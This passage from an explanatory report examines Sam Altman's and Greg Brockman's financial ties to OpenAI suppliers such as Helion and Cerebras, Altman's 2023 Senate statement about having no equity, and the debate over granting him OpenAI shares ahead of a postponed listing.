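When a chief executive steps aside, the company's president is an obvious person to take over. OpenAI's president, Brockman, has his own stakes in Helion and Cerebras, as The American Bazaar reported from his testimony. He also owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) described these ties as deeper than previously known.

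Brockman abstained from the board's vote on Helion, so he appears to have followed the same rule as Altman. When neither man takes part, the decision falls to outside directors and to executives junior to both. Unlike Altman, Brockman owns OpenAI shares, so he would lose money if OpenAI overpaid a supplier.

### Reddit and Cerebras

Musk's lawyer said that OpenAI's 2024 deal to use Reddit's content was worth $200 million and that Altman, then a large shareholder in Reddit, had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman replied that the deal arose from mediation after a threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that the board gave final approval.

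If the board did ask Altman to negotiate, that is a better defence than calling the arrangement a recusal. Directors may decide that an executive's knowledge is worth the risk of a conflict if they understand the conflict. The trial produced no evidence that the price was too high.

Press reports give very different values for Altman's stake in Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for running AI models, because they value it at different dates. Court documents showed that he had 89,373 shares, worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. That is about $36 each, close to the price in Cerebras's 2025 funding round. The company went public in May 2026 at $185 a share, which made his holding worth about $16 million, the figure in The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. Trading opened at $350, which explains the figure of about $30 million in Fahrutdinov's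 *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. Brockman had about 77,000 shares.

OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from Cerebras and lent the company $1 billion. The agreement had grown to $20 billion by April, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). In return, OpenAI received rights to Cerebras shares, some of which it earns as it pays for chips. The Information reported that OpenAI's stake could grow from about 3 per cent to 11 per cent and that the windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion.

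Critics call such arrangements circular, because money passes from one company to another and comes back as orders or shares. In Central Florida Public Media's *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial* (2026), the reporter Rachael Myrow notes that they are common in Silicon Valley and that Musk makes them too. In this case, the arrangement also brings Altman's interests closer to OpenAI's. He appeared in a video promoting the share sale of Cerebras, a company in which OpenAI stood to gain hundreds of times as much as he did. Altman described his safeguard in general terms, telling the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice.

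Later events count against the idea that Altman steers business to Cerebras. In autumn 2026 OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips for the fastest mode of its GPT-6.1 Sol model, and Cerebras's shares fell 20 per cent in a week, according to 杨, in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴*. Altman then wrote on X that Cerebras was a "close partner", and the shares rose by as much as 9.5 per cent on the next trading day, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). If he had kept all his shares, a rise of that size would have added only about $3 million to the value of his holding, even at the first-day opening price.

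### Oklo, Rain AI and newer ventures

Altman was chairman of Oklo, which designs small nuclear fission reactors, and took it public in 2024 through a merger with an investment company he had co-founded. He stepped down in April 2025. Oklo said he left to avoid a conflict of interest if it negotiated to supply OpenAI or other AI companies. As at Helion, leaving the board did not in itself end his financial interest. Oklo was not among the nine companies on the list of OpenAI's business partners shown at the trial, which suggests that it had no deal with OpenAI by then.

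In an older case, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on chips from the startup Rain AI once they became available. Wired reported the deal in December 2023, along with Altman's personal investment of more than $1 million in the company. Rain is also missing from the court's list, although the list included Reddit, where Altman had already sold his shares. The most likely explanation is that the purchase never went ahead. The letter predates the conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI announced in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how the present safeguards work.

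Altman has continued to connect OpenAI with companies he has ties to. In the summer of 2025 he approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office had invested, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The plan included data centres in space. People close to OpenAI said in April 2026 that the talks were no longer active. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman had helped to establish. He holds no equity in Merge but sits on its board, according to Business Today, so he still has divided loyalties.

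### World and proof of personhood

Altman co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, formerly Worldcoin. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital credential showing that they are human and have not registered before. Critics say that Altman is selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI helps to create. As OpenAI's models get better at passing for people online, more websites will need proof of personhood. This complaint does not depend on World having a contract with OpenAI.

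World is not on the court's list of companies that had done business with OpenAI. A deal between the two would raise the usual questions about price and recusal, but the existing accusation is about OpenAI's ordinary products, from which Altman cannot recuse himself. For example, if OpenAI made its models' output easier to identify as machine-made, websites might have less need for World's credentials.

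The charge is weaker as an account of Altman's motives. Several companies make models that can imitate people, and some developers release theirs for anyone to download and modify, so the demand for proof of personhood would grow even if OpenAI stopped work. Altman could also sincerely regard World as a precaution against a change he expects anyway. Critics would need an example of an OpenAI product decision that helped World but harmed OpenAI's users or its mission.

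## Whether Altman should own OpenAI shares

One possible remedy for Altman's conflicts of interest is to give him OpenAI shares, so that he too would lose money if OpenAI overpaid a supplier. OpenAI's board has discussed this, and Altman now says he should have taken shares long ago. But shares would also give him a personal reason to put growth ahead of the mission.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

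On 16 May 2023 Altman testified about AI regulation to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said no and added, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he did the job because he loved it.

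Altman did have a small indirect interest in OpenAI through his stake in Y Combinator, which had a stake in the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he acknowledged this at a conference five weeks after the hearing and called the interest "immaterial". He also said he had wondered about taking a single share "so I never have to answer this question again".

In December 2023 Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had testified beside Altman in May, wrote that Altman's claim to have no equity was "only half the truth", and that he should have disclosed an interest that might be worth tens of millions of dollars. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) returned to the issue after The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. A source who knows several OpenAI investors told him that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI, which would be worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852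 billion.

Altman owns only part of Y Combinator's holding. He calls his interest tiny, which is plausible, but neither he nor anyone else has published its size. A 1 per cent share of the holding would be worth about $50 million. His share would have to be about a third to match the value of his stake in Helion.

Altman confirmed the indirect interest at Musk's trial in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

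Altman's answer to Kennedy was accurate if "equity" means shares that he held himself. He also mentioned the Y Combinator interest in public soon afterwards, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But the senator wanted to know what Altman stood to gain, and Altman could have answered fully with one more sentence. The omission matters more because OpenAI's board dismissed him six months later over a lack of candour than because of the money involved.

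### The reported 7 per cent stake

In September 2024, as OpenAI was planning to reduce the nonprofit's control of its business, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7 per cent of the company. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion.

According to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), Altman told employees that week that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made any decisions.

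Bloomberg could still have been right, since executives, advisers or investors could have been working with a figure of 7 per cent before anyone took it to the board. Altman was also careful to speak of "current" plans. At the same staff meeting, he and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said investors were concerned that he had no shares. At least some of the pressure for a grant therefore came from people who had invested in OpenAI or were about to.

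The restructuring went ahead a year later, apparently without giving Altman shares. OpenAI's published list of shareholders names no individuals, so it doesn't show whether he owns any. But Reuters reported during the trial in May 2026 that he had no direct equity, and he said the same in an interview that autumn. There are no reliable reports of a new proposal to give him shares. If OpenAI goes public, its registration document will have to list the shares each director and senior executive owns, including any granted to Altman.

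### The "OpenAI Files"

In June 2025, while the restructuring was still being negotiated, two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a collection of criticisms called the "OpenAI Files". It listed companies linked to Altman whose business overlapped with OpenAI's, and the groups presented these as potential conflicts of interest.

The groups mostly gathered evidence that was already public, and its quality varied. SEC filings show that Altman controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Oklo's filings show that he was its chairman. The charge that he hid the fund from his directors depends on Helen Toner's recollection. In 2025, outsiders had to rely largely on press reports for information about his stakes in private companies. The list of holdings shown at Musk's trial a year later provided stronger evidence for some of these stakes. Altman has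 responded to such charges, including under oath, by saying that he disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate.

### The case for giving him shares

Most founders own a large part of their companies, and investors want them to, because a chief executive who owns shares gains and loses along with the other owners. "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest," Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Fortune (2024) when the 7 per cent figure was in the news.

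Republican state attorneys general made a similar argument about Altman in their letter to the SEC of 12 May 2026. They wrote that because he has no direct equity, "his personal financial interests have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". The quotation comes from a repost of the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny* by Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026).

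Ten attorneys general signed the letter, though the Journal article and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* name six. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists Montana (which led the effort), West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. The Journal's reporters had seen a copy of the letter, perhaps before the last four states joined.

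The attorneys general were worried about public pensions. A listed OpenAI would be so large that index funds would have to hold it, making state pension funds "forced buyers", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Retired teachers could then lose money if Altman steered OpenAI into bad deals with his own companies. The letter asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI disclosed such conflicts and any transactions involving its executives. It also asked for more detail about Altman's dismissal in 2023.

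The letter accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing", but the public evidence doesn't support a charge that strong. The accusation relies on the Journal's own April reporting, which described conflicts of interest and a Helion investment that OpenAI turned down. The point about alignment is sounder because it doesn't depend on misconduct. It is also less partisan than its source, since OpenAI's investors had raised the same concern two years earlier.

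It is much less clear that shares would solve the problem. Suppose Altman owned 7 per cent of OpenAI and kept his 31 per cent of Helion. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, his OpenAI shares would lose about $7 million and his Helion shares would gain about $31 million, leaving him about $24 million better off.

The gap between Altman's gain and his share of OpenAI's loss is far wider when a deal raises the price of all Helion's shares. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion. Judging by what other investors paid in June 2026, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $280 million. If Altman had owned 7 per cent of OpenAI, he would have borne about $20 million of that loss and made a paper gain of around $9 billion on his Helion shares.

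A grant might still change his priorities more broadly. At a valuation of $852 billion, 7 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion, many times his present fortune, so he would have a great deal to lose if a scandal over one of his smaller companies damaged OpenAI. But Altman could remove the conflict over Helion more simply, without a grant from OpenAI, by selling his Helion shares or handing them to an independent trustee with instructions to sell.

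### The case against

OpenAI's board can partly manage Altman's conflict of interest over Helion by keeping him out of decisions about it. If he owned OpenAI shares instead, recusal would not work, because the board cannot keep him out of every decision that affects OpenAI's value.

Owning OpenAI shares would also give Altman a new conflict of interest in the decisions that matter most for safety, such as whether to delay a model. If he held $60 billion of shares and a delay cut the company's value by 5 per cent, he would lose $3 billion on paper. His energy and chip investments may already give him a reason to favour rapid growth, but their value depends less on any single OpenAI decision, since delaying one model would hardly change what Helion is worth.

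A large shareholding could make Altman more cautious about accidents that would ruin OpenAI, because he would lose money too. But much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people with no connection to the company, and the share price would reflect that harm only if courts, regulators or customers made OpenAI pay for it. OpenAI could require Altman to hold his shares for many years, which would make him care less about the next quarter but give him no more reason to prevent harm that OpenAI never has to pay for.

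Brockman, for example, owns about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth almost $30 billion, although he told the court that he had put in none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked him why he had not given most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit, and questioned him about a 2017 journal entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

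The entry dates from the year the founders were arguing over how to set up a for-profit company. It suggests that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth at the time, but not that his shares have since affected a decision about safety. Altman, by contrast, testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that".

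Musk's lawyers criticised Brockman for owning so much of OpenAI and Altman for owning so much of its suppliers. The two complaints are consistent, but together they leave both men's arrangements open to suspicion. A 1 per cent change in OpenAI's value changes the value of Brockman's stake by about $300 million, which gives him a strong financial reason to want the company to grow. If the board gave Altman a similar stake, OpenAI's two most prominent executives would both have billions of dollars that depended on its share price.

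### Altman's regret and the postponed listing

Altman has come to see his lack of shares as a mistake. He told Vanity Fair in an interview published in October 2026 that his only exposure to OpenAI was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through Y Combinator, and that having no equity had been "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". He said that most people do not think about the world that way, and that he wished he had just taken the stock. Dina (2026) reports these remarks in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* and notes that Vanity Fair's owner, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

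Altman is probably right that people distrust an explanation they find hard to believe, and running one of the world's most valuable companies for almost no pay invites questions about his motives. But owning OpenAI shares from the start would not have addressed his main critics' complaints. The directors who dismissed him complained about his candour, and the attorneys general about his deals with other companies.

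The interviewer asked whether Altman did the job for power. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and the chance to leave a mark. If that is his motive, the debate about equity may overstate how much money drives him. Someone who wants to be the person who brought AGI into the world has a reason to hurry whether or not he owns shares in the company.

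Altman also said that once OpenAI is public, it will put its mission first even if the share price suffers. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the stock dropped, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He said OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. An earlier opinion article in Fortune (2026) about the same promise warned that ordinary investors would "bear the brunt" if shareholder returns and the charitable mission came into conflict.

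OpenAI has not yet had to keep the promise under pressure from stock market investors. On 11 September 2026, the day he recorded the Vanity Fair interview, Altman told Fortune's editor that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A researcher who had just resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had publicly accused AI companies of moving too fast. By early December OpenAI had still not listed its shares.

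The delay is some evidence that Altman will accept a commercial cost for the sake of safety, though the cost to OpenAI may be small. The company has raised more than $180 billion privately, and Altman said it felt no pressure to list. He also has less to lose by waiting than Brockman or OpenAI's staff, who own shares they might want to sell. OpenAI's growth slowed that autumn, but this was not the restraint Altman had promised, because the company was missing its own targets. EconoTimes reported that its annualised revenue stood at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.
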